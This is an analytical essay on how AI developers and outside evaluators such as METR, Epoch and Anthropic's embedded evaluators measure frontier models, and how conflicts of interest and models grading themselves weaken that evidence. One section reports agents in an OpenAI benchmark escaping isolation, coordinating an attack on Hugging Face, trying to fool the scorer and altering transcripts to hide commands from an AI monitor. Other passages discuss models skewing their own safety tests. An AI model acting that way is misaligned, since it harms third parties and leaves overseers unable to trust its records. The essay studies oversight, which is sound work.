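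A holdout set gives a more direct test. If access to the solutions helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the others. Epoch first planned a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would see the questions but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that a proper test needed problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. Staff with the questions could work out the answers themselves.

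By the time Epoch tested GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI had all 290 private questions in Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions, while Epoch withheld the questions and solutions for the other 20. This largely answers Romer's objection for those 20, although the questions still reach OpenAI's servers when Epoch tests an OpenAI model. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes one such test, which staff ran by hand on the ChatGPT website.

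| Model and tier | Problems whose solutions OpenAI has | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |

Epoch reports that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences is statistically significant. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the 95 per cent interval for the 10-point gap runs from about −5 to +25 points, so a sizeable advantage remains possible. In Tier 4 the model scored higher on the held-out problems, but those problems may be easier.

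Epoch AI now states OpenAI's role on FrontierMath's pages and promises to tell contributors about funding and data access before they take part. Epoch's *Our funding* also lists a $70,000 grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath.

### What an outside auditor would need

A developer that audits a benchmark on which it competes has an interest in the result. Stalled scores on SWE-bench Verified made progress look slow, and a finding that the tests were broken offered a welcome explanation. But OpenAI also published evidence that its own model had seen some of the answers, and it retracted its advice on SWE-bench Pro within five months. An outsider's audit, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, supports OpenAI's findings and reports that 15 to 24 per cent of the full set was unsolvable. Its author had told the benchmark's maintainers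 and received no reply.

The faults OpenAI reported are therefore probably real. Its conflict of interest matters more for what it chose to examine and when it published. Outsiders can't know whether it would have searched as hard for undeserved passes if its models had been comfortably ahead.

An outsider can already read and run SWE-bench's public tasks. To check the audits, they would also need the full list of tasks reviewed, the filter's instructions, and the verdict each reviewer gave before any discussion, including the flags that people rejected. They could then draw their own sample of passes and failures from several companies' models. Scores for every model before and after a repair would show which models gained from it.

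Outsiders can check much less of FrontierMath, because only 12 of its 338 problems are public. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, another LessWrong post, a reader describes finding a meaningless formula in the first public example, and the problem's author confirmed the mistake. Publishing the rest could expose more errors, but it would also let models memorise the answers, as they did with SWE-bench Verified. Epoch could instead let outside mathematicians check a random sample in confidence and publish the number of errors. Under the terms it disclosed in 2025, it would need OpenAI's written permission to show them the problems that OpenAI commissioned.

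## What developers disclose about models that help evaluate themselves

OpenAI published its audits of coding benchmarks as separate articles. Developers more often describe their testing in a system card, a long document released with a new model that reports the tests and their results. A system card is much like a medical case report, in which a doctor describes one patient. The doctor knows details nobody else could supply, but also chose the case and decided what to leave out. A case report can establish that something happened, but it's weak evidence of how often it happens, or of whether other doctors see the same thing and don't report it.

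### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own test software

In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that staff working under time pressure had used the model extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the software used to evaluate it, analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic noted the risk that a misaligned model (one with goals its developer didn't intend) could influence the software that measures its abilities.

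Anthropic thought this risk wasn't significant for Opus 4.6 because it considered models trained with its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. It also warned that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Anthropic wrote that it was monitoring the problem and developing mitigations, but it didn't describe the mitigations there.

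An outsider could hardly have discovered this, so the disclosure is valuable. But in that brief passage Anthropic doesn't specify which evaluations the model worked on, how many changes it made or who reviewed them, so a reader can't tell which of the card's scores depend on the model's work.

Fixing a software fault can change an evaluation's score even when no hidden goals are involved. Suppose an evaluation has 500 tasks, the software crashes on 40 of them, and the model solves 360 of the other 460. If crashed tasks count as failures, the score is 72 per cent. If Claude repairs the software by making it skip those tasks, the score rises to 78 per cent. Either rule might be defensible, but someone has to notice that the rule has changed.

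In a test of dangerous abilities, mistakes that lower the score are the most worrying because they make the model look safer than it is. Staff also have less reason to look for them, since a reassuring result doesn't delay a launch. Anthropic reduced this risk by testing several versions of Opus 4.6 from different points in training and, for many of its dangerous-capability results, reporting whichever version scored highest. This protects against a failed run of one version, but not against a fault in software that all the versions shared.

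### How much the two reasons support

Anthropic's second reason rests partly on tests that Opus 4.6 helped to run. A model with dangerous goals might deliberately skew such tests, so a clean result is weaker evidence than if the model had played no part.

A simple calculation shows how much a model's involvement in its own evaluation could weaken the evidence from a clean result. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 1 per cent chance that a model has dangerous goals, and that testing would reveal them 90 per cent of the time. If testing finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. If the model's involvement halves the detection rate to 45 per cent, the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent. If the tests could no longer detect such goals, the chance would stay at 1 per cent.

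That starting figure of 1 per cent corresponds to Anthropic's first reason, and the argument depends more on that reason as the tests become less trustworthy. Anthropic doesn't quantify it. The company's confidence presumably comes from experience with earlier Claude models, several of which it also assessed with the help of Claude graders.

*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a post on LessWrong, makes much the same complaint. It calls Anthropic more open than any other leading developer, but argues that Anthropic acknowledged the circularity without resolving it. This seems a fair criticism of the passage. The card as a whole gives the conclusion some non-circular support, because Anthropic also used reports from employees who had tried the model in their own work, a review of the training data, and methods that examine a model's internal workings. The UK AI Security Institute,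 Apollo Research and Andon Labs also ran external tests.

These sources differ in how far they depend on Claude. Employees can notice the model doing something odd without relying on the evaluation software, though their reports mostly catch frequent or conspicuous behaviour. External testers work for separate organisations, but they may use Claude as a tool. AISI, for example, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to conduct its tests of other Claude models.

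Anthropic also separates the work internally. Specialist teams evaluate the model and write a report, which a team called Alignment Stress Testing critiques. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide which safeguards the model needs. The Alignment Stress Testing team can catch weak reasoning in the report, but it would have to inspect the code or the raw results to catch a fault in the test software. Its members also still work for the company that is preparing to release the model.

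Engineers can check a model's changes to scoring code fairly easily by keeping the earlier version, running both versions on the same stored answers, and reading every answer on which the verdicts differ. If 20 verdicts out of 2,000 have changed, one person can read all 20 answers in an afternoon. The check would show which verdicts the model's changes affected, but it doesn't work where the old version crashed, and it misses faults that were already there.

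### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic relied mainly on human judgement to decide whether Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4. The threshold is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to a model's abilities. A model crosses it if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for Anthropic. The company had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule this out, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. Anthropic therefore based its decision mostly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of employees.

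None of the 16 participants believed that Opus 4.6 could fully automate such jobs with current or near-future scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. But some thought it might already be close to the threshold with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. In one automated test, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. The survey results therefore depend partly on what scaffolding participants imagined.

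Sixteen participants is also a small sample. If they were drawn at random from a large staff, up to about 17 per cent of that staff could hold the opposite view, at 95 per cent confidence. Asking more colleagues would reduce this uncertainty but not any bias the staff share. They work for the same employer and use the same tools, and they may know that a "yes" would create new obligations for the company.

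Anthropic's risk report from the same month also used a survey about model use, possibly the same one. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had shared its questions, and details of how it followed up with participants, in a document that isn't public.

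METR also argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Suppose AI makes 80 per cent of a project five times as fast and can't help with the rest. The project then takes 0.8/5 + 0.2 = 0.36 of the original time, so research moves nearly three times as fast. Every employee could still truthfully answer that the model can't replace a researcher. This is a problem of construct validity, which a larger sample wouldn't fix.

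Anthropic reduced how much depended on the survey. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable frontier model, to the standard AI R&D-4 would require, so that compliance wouldn't rest on such a difficult judgement. In the report for Opus 4.6, Anthropic concluded that the risk of the model's own actions contributing to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". METR reviewed the report with access to some unpublished evidence.

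Preparing the safeguard before the company knows whether the model has crossed the threshold seems a better response to uncertain measurement than a larger survey, because a wrong answer then does less harm. The people writing the report still have to rely on evidence about how the model behaves, so they need to know how far Claude helped to produce it.

### When Claude checks Claude's work

The warning about code that nobody fully understands became more pressing as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's software. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how people first wrote all the code, then chatbots produced short pieces of it, and then models did much more. By then Claude was writing about 80 per cent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and human review had become the bottleneck. HotHardware's *Claude Is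 Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that an automated Claude reviewer now examines every proposed code change.

An automated reviewer is clearly better than no review, but it may miss the mistakes that the model writing the code tends to make. Suppose Claude produces 100 faulty changes. Fifty have ordinary faults, and a Claude reviewer catches 40 of them. The other 50 have faults that come from assumptions the whole model family shares, and the reviewer catches only 5 of those. A human reviewer is slower and catches 25 of each kind.

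| Review | Ordinary faults left | Shared faults left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| One Claude reviewer | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Two Claude reviewers | 2 | 40.5 | about 43 |
| One Claude reviewer and one person | 5 | 22.5 | about 28 |

Working alone, the person catches 50 of the original 100 faults and the Claude reviewer catches 45, but as a second reviewer the person removes more than twice as many faults as another Claude does. These figures are invented, and the true rates could be very different.

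A developer might ask one of its models to review another model's alignment assessment, the part of a system card that covers the model's goals and behaviour. People could confirm any specific fault the reviewing model found, such as a table that contradicts the text, but its approval would be much weaker evidence that the assessment is sound. A useful disclosure would include the reviewer's full comments, the material it saw and the changes staff made in response.

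Outside commentators objected to how much Anthropic relied on its own models. In a review of the card, also titled *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that most of it consisted of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision, even when people had noticed something strange. He added that outside testers had only days. "Most" is his estimate, and the card includes human and external evidence. But if two Claude models agree about a third, a reader can hardly tell whether they are right or merely share an assumption.

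Mowshowitz also quotes the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who credited Anthropic with publishing details that most companies wouldn't, but argued that openness can't replace oversight and called for independent evaluators with real authority. Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, though criticism like Wildeford's could discourage other companies from being as candid.

Anthropic has since proposed something close to the first half of Wildeford's request. In September 2026, it announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that evaluators from several outside organisations would work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics. This could make the checking more independent institutionally, but it would be technically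 independent only if the evaluators didn't rely on Claude to read the records. Relying on Claude will be tempting because there are so many records to read.

### Anthropic's research automation index

Those key figures include the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without any human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the levels that matter most for the results:

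- At AL3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI finds a problem, decides what to do, and develops, tests and deploys the solution.

Claude led 26 per cent of the work (AL4) in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. "Leads" is a strong word for AL4, since the person giving the prompt still chooses the task.

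The company based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own Claude models to rate how much of the work Claude had done. The formula for an imperfect grader shows how rating errors could distort the result. If the true share of AL4 work were 20 per cent, and the rater recognised 90 per cent of it but also labelled 10 per cent of other work as AL4, the measured share would be 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.26, which is the published figure.

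With the same error rates, the rater would have reported 10 per cent in February even if there had been no AL4 work. It reported less than 1 per cent. If the rating method stayed the same, its false-alarm rate then must have been about 1 per cent or lower, so a constant tendency to exaggerate Claude's role can't explain most of the rise. But that tendency might have changed, because a rater has more chances to misclassify work as more of it approaches the border between collaborating and leading.

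The records are another possible source of error. A researcher may settle on an experiment during a walk and never write down why, while an agent leaves a log of every command. The rater would then see far more evidence of Claude's contribution than of the researcher's. If staff began to document their use of agents more carefully between February and August, the index would rise even if the division of labour hadn't changed.

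The result also depends on how the index weights tasks. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks, and those 26 would each take a person one hour, while the other 74 would each take ten hours. Claude then leads 26 per cent of the tasks but only about 3 per cent of the work measured in human hours. Both figures are correct, but readers would draw quite different conclusions from them about how close the company is to automating its research.

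The best check would be for people to rate a random sample of the records without seeing Claude's ratings, and for Anthropic to publish how often they agreed with Claude at the border between AL3 and AL4. Agreement over the whole scale could look high simply because everyone recognises work with no AI in it. The raters would also need to interview some of the researchers, because they can't find undocumented human contributions in the records.

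A biased developer could want the index to move in either direction. A high figure is good advertising for Claude and supports the company's argument that the industry should slow down, but it may also alarm regulators. The index is therefore less suspect than a safety score, which a biased developer would want to move in only one direction.

Anthropic also published figures on its oversight of AI agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor examined every action before it took effect and blocked one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 of the month's billion or more decisions. A second system reviewed activity afterwards and flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 a week reached a person.

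People therefore saw about one in every 2,000 transcripts that the second system had flagged. These figures describe the monitors' workload, not their accuracy. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed most of the bad actions. To find out which, staff would need to read a random sample of unflagged activity, as with the transcript scanners.

Outside checks of Anthropic's figures may also be hard for readers to assess. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In response, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's own analysis of how fast it is progressing and where it stands against its scaling policy, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

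### What OpenAI and Meta have made public

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro is more informative in one respect than Anthropic's disclosure about Opus 4.6, because engineers and AI agents both checked the same tasks. But the audit covered a public benchmark, not the test software OpenAI uses to decide whether a new model is safe to release.

OpenAI has also published a measurement of its models that needs no grader. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, released a chart of pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his own company's chart, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, recounts. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how well it does so:

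loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log₂(probability the model gave to each fragment that actually came next)

Suppose a text has four fragments, and the model gave them probabilities of ½, ¼, ¼ and ⅛. The negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the loss, which is their average, is 2. A lower loss means better prediction. The perplexity is 2², or 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely fragments.

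The text itself is the answer key, so no AI grader can bias the result. The developer still chooses the text and runs the calculation. If the model was trained on that text, its loss will be misleadingly low. Companies also split text into fragments differently, so a fair comparison needs the same text and a common unit, such as loss per character.

Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and promise not to pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan sees drawbacks in using loss this way. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as an assistant, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do and how safely they behave. Loss measures a narrow property fairly cleanly, while Anthropic's index measures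 something closer to what the public wants to know, but with much less certainty. Once a limit is binding, a company would also benefit from measuring its loss favourably, so an outsider would need to calculate it.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has argued that AI companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers to ensure that models are safe, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. This doesn't show whether Meta uses its own models to write, repair or grade the tests it runs on them. A developer that discloses nothing about this may rely on its models as heavily as Anthropic does, so a lack of disclosure in a system card isn't evidence that people did the work.

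## Reports from outside evaluators: access, money and borrowed tools

An outside evaluator can sometimes learn what a system card leaves out, but only with access that the developer agrees to give. In 2026 METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI investigating a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents. It took no payment for either job, but in both it relied on the company's data and free use of the company's AI models.

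### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that some of the data came from unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October.

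The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only one way of doing the analysis. With other choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, or that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise METR.

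METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but this estimate is much shakier because nobody can observe Anthropic working without AI. On a simple reading, if the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and the rate without it would be 1.2. In Slack polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company.

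METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic said in public and in private. In August Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic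 risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose that it had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of what it had seen but couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

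According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, since faster progress is the risk METR was studying. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and readers have to trust that METR would have noticed if the redactions hid anything merely embarrassing.

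METR disclosed several facts that might count against the assessment. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

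Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which developers bill for model use, and METR used them mostly for data analysis. Claude models therefore probably helped measure how much Claude had accelerated Anthropic. This matters little for a calculation from a table of scores, because a person can rerun it. It would matter more if Claude had summarised interviews or internal documents, because a reader can't tell from a summary what it omits.

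### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit a given software weakness and retrieve hidden data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that these agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could fool it.

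Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Reading 70,000 messages at 10 seconds each would take 194 hours, and three people working six ten-hour days have 180. The transcripts, which were extremely long, would take more time still. The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents".

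METR adjusted for this unreliability in places. The classifier that sorted messages by purpose was especially bad at separating attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to alter logs, so METR merged the two categories. For another finding, it randomly sampled 30 agents' runs and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to a single organising agent. That is 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 15 to 49. The interval is wide because the sample is small, but a person can check 30 runs by hand.

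The investigators also had only six days to understand the context. They first thought "PHASEONE" in the messages was a stage of a project, and didn't learn until their third visit that it was an agent's name.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. They believed that an AI model would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found such changes in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. That figure excludes any changes that fooled the investigators, whether human or AI. Logs that the agents couldn't reach would be better evidence of what they did.

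OpenAI assembled the data, and a small share of the activity was missing from it. When METR questioned how OpenAI had built the first datasets, and later pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and provided more. This suggests good faith, but it shows how much the findings depended on what OpenAI chose to share. OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes and several related incidents were outside the agreed scope. The Decoder reports that METR has called for fuller investigations, which would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether the developer's fixes address the cause. These could take weeks or months.

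OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. It limited METR to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in METR's private report to the company. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

METR also acknowledged that its investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, but readers can't tell whether, or where, it softened the wording.

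### Rivals testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's released models, and published the results that August. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in tests of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more questions but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude models to help with simulated misuse.

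A rival doesn't need the other company's money, and it has expertise that small evaluators may lack. But it gains if the other company's models look bad. It might also hold back, because the other company is testing its models at the same time. Anthropic's tests relied partly on Claude models to question the target and score the results, so they depended on a competitor's models rather than the target's own model family.

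Two companies could measure this effect by having both their graders mark the same transcripts. Suppose a Claude grader scores Claude's transcripts at 8.0 for safety and GPT's at 7.0, while a GPT grader gives them 7.4 and 7.2. The transcripts are the same, so the drop in the gap from 1.0 to 0.2 must come from the graders. In 2025 each company ran its own tests, so the results don't allow this comparison.

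### Access, money and staff

A developer can weaken an evaluation by allowing too little time for it. SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. It got four and reduced the scope of its work, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

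Evaluators might also soften their reports to keep their access. METR's record is some evidence against this. In May METR published a review finding that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and in October Anthropic widened METR's access. But METR is only one organisation, and a well-known one, so its case is weak evidence. A developer can replace a smaller evaluator more easily, and an evaluator that lost its access would have little left to publish.

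METR accepts no payment for risk assessments but does take access and tokens from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of free credits, roughly 3 per cent of the $13.6 million METR received in contributions in 2024. METR has since raised commitments of about $71 million, according to CNBC (2026), so it could probably pay for that many credits itself. It would still have needed OpenAI's cooperation, because OpenAI also gave the team unusually high limits on how fast it could use the models.

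Accenture has a more direct financial tie. Anthropic is paying for staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to evaluate its models from inside the company. Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote its tools to businesses, and NPR reports that the companies' press releases about the evaluation didn't address this potential conflict. Accenture could therefore lose more than the evaluation fee if it reports an unfavourable finding. Anthropic has said funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

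Personal ties are harder to avoid in such a small field. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Excluding everyone with a tie could leave an evaluator without the people it needs. It seems a sensible compromise to disclose the tie and have an unconnected colleague review the work, as METR did with the job offer.

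### Borrowed tools

When a developer gives an evaluator free credits, the credits usually determine which models do the analysis. In the Hugging Face investigation, the credits paid for OpenAI's models, and the transcripts came from OpenAI's agents.

One worry is that a model might deliberately mislead the people using it. In a thread archived by The Code, one of the investigators wrote that they had no strong reason to expect this of the AIs they used, but that investigating such incidents would probably get harder. A more likely problem for now is that the models share the agents' judgement. Suppose an agent decides that its task is impossible and breaking into a server is a fair way to find out why. A model with similar training may treat this as normal and summarise it as "debugging", and a person who reads only the summary would have no reason to look further.

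An evaluator can test for this by giving 100 randomly chosen transcripts to another company's model as well. If the two models disagree on 12, a person can read those 12, but also needs to read some of the other 88, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes. If the person finds no errors in 30 of those 88, up to about 10 per cent of the verdicts the models agreed on could still be wrong.

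Evaluators also use a developer's models to check their own reasoning. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, estimated how much coding agents had raised the output of Anthropic's researchers. He started with Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and concluded that their research output had more than doubled. He disclosed that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

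This use of Claude does little harm, because any reader can redo the published derivation and will know from the disclosure that it needs checking. Kwa's assumptions are a bigger source of doubt. For example, he assumed that a line of code is as good as it was before 2025. He noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

A developer can also change a tool while an evaluator is using it. In the invented medical test, suppose models A and B both get 75 per cent of the charity's questions right. The sibling marks A's answers in March and B's in April, and the company updates the sibling in between. Both versions pass 90 per cent of right answers, but the old one fails 80 per cent of wrong answers and the new one fails 70 per cent. A then scores 72.5 per cent and B scores 75 per cent, so the charity reports a lead for B that comes entirely from the update.

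Marking both models' answers together in shuffled order would spread the effect of a change in the sibling's marking across both models. The charity could also detect an update by having the sibling mark the same 200 stored answers every week. If eight verdicts change, all from fail to pass, the sibling has probably become more lenient, since eight random changes would all go the same way less than 1 per cent of the time.

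Using a dated version of the grader prevents unannounced changes for as long as the company offers that version. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that repeating an evaluation may require a nearly identical model version and full documentation of the original procedure, both of which are often hard to get. Repeating it may also require a nearly identical version of the grader and full documentation of how it was used, which are often just as hard to get.

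Evaluators risk exposing private questions when they send them to a developer's service, as Epoch AI does when it tests OpenAI's models on FrontierMath. Using a developer's model as a grader can expose more, because the prompt often includes the answer key. Developers commonly promise not to train on business customers' data. They would have a lot to lose by breaking that promise, but evaluators cannot verify that they keep it.

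Suppose the charity's 300 questions and answers end up in the training data. The company's next model would otherwise score 80 per cent, but it has memorised 50 of the answers. It gets those 50 right and 80 per cent of the other 250, for a score of 83.3 per cent. The 3.3-point gain is slightly larger than A's original 3-point lead over B.

The charity could send only 200 of the questions, hold back 100, and later compare a new model's scores on the two parts. This would reveal a large leak but probably not one of this size, because the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points.

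An open model that the evaluator runs on its own computers avoids several of these problems. The developer can't update or withdraw it, and the questions and answers never leave the evaluator's machines. But it may be a weaker grader, and it may have been trained on text generated by models in the same family as the one being tested, so the evaluator still has to compare its grades with human ones.

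Disclosure about tools varies even within one organisation. METR's general funding statement is clear about payment, but it says only that METR uses companies' access and tokens for "evaluations, research, and engineering", which doesn't separate grading a model from other uses such as writing code. The Hugging Face report is more informative because it gives the cost of the credits and warns that unreliable AI agents did much of the analysis. A full disclosure would also name each model and version, list the steps it performed, give its error rate on a sample that people had checked, and state whether private questions or answers passed through a developer's service.

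The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessments that check a developer's own work from "robustness" assessments, in which outsiders apply methods they chose themselves. An assessor could meet this second definition and still use the developer's models to carry out those methods, so a claim of methodological independence doesn't show that the evaluation is technically independent.

### Evaluators inside the companies

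Outside evaluators have often had to test a nearly finished model in the days before its release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues that tests of the final model come too late. The Hugging Face attack supports this argument. One of the models involved was internal to OpenAI and the harm happened during an evaluation, so a test just before release couldn't have prevented it.

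In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture that month. In October it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and the promised access to internal systems, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports.

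Anthropic is creating three levels of outside evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest level. Evaluators at the lowest level, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval.

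METR has worked under several sets of terms this year, which the table compares. For its *Frontier Risk Report* in May, METR gave each participating company a private report. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control.

| Arrangement | What the developer can keep out of the published report |
|---|---|
| Lowest level at Anthropic | Any result |
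| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Non-public evidence that the company doesn't approve |
| METR at OpenAI, August 2026 | Non-public information beyond the broad scope and terms of the work |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Non-public information, but not the main conclusions about risk |
| METR embedded at Anthropic since October 2026 | Limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture |

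The narrower terms for embedded work didn't cover the November assessment, which McCandlish described as a separate project. Some of the evidence that Anthropic removed from that assessment, such as forecasts and details of bottlenecks, doesn't obviously fit any of the categories reported for the embedded team. METR's first embedded report will therefore be a good test of whether the new terms let the public see more. METR can also explain publicly what kind of evidence Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the decision.

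Embedding evaluators in a company may make an evaluation less technically independent. If confidential records have to stay on the company's machines, its own models may be the easiest to use for analysing them, or the only ones available. The company could address this by letting evaluators install an open model of their choice on those machines.

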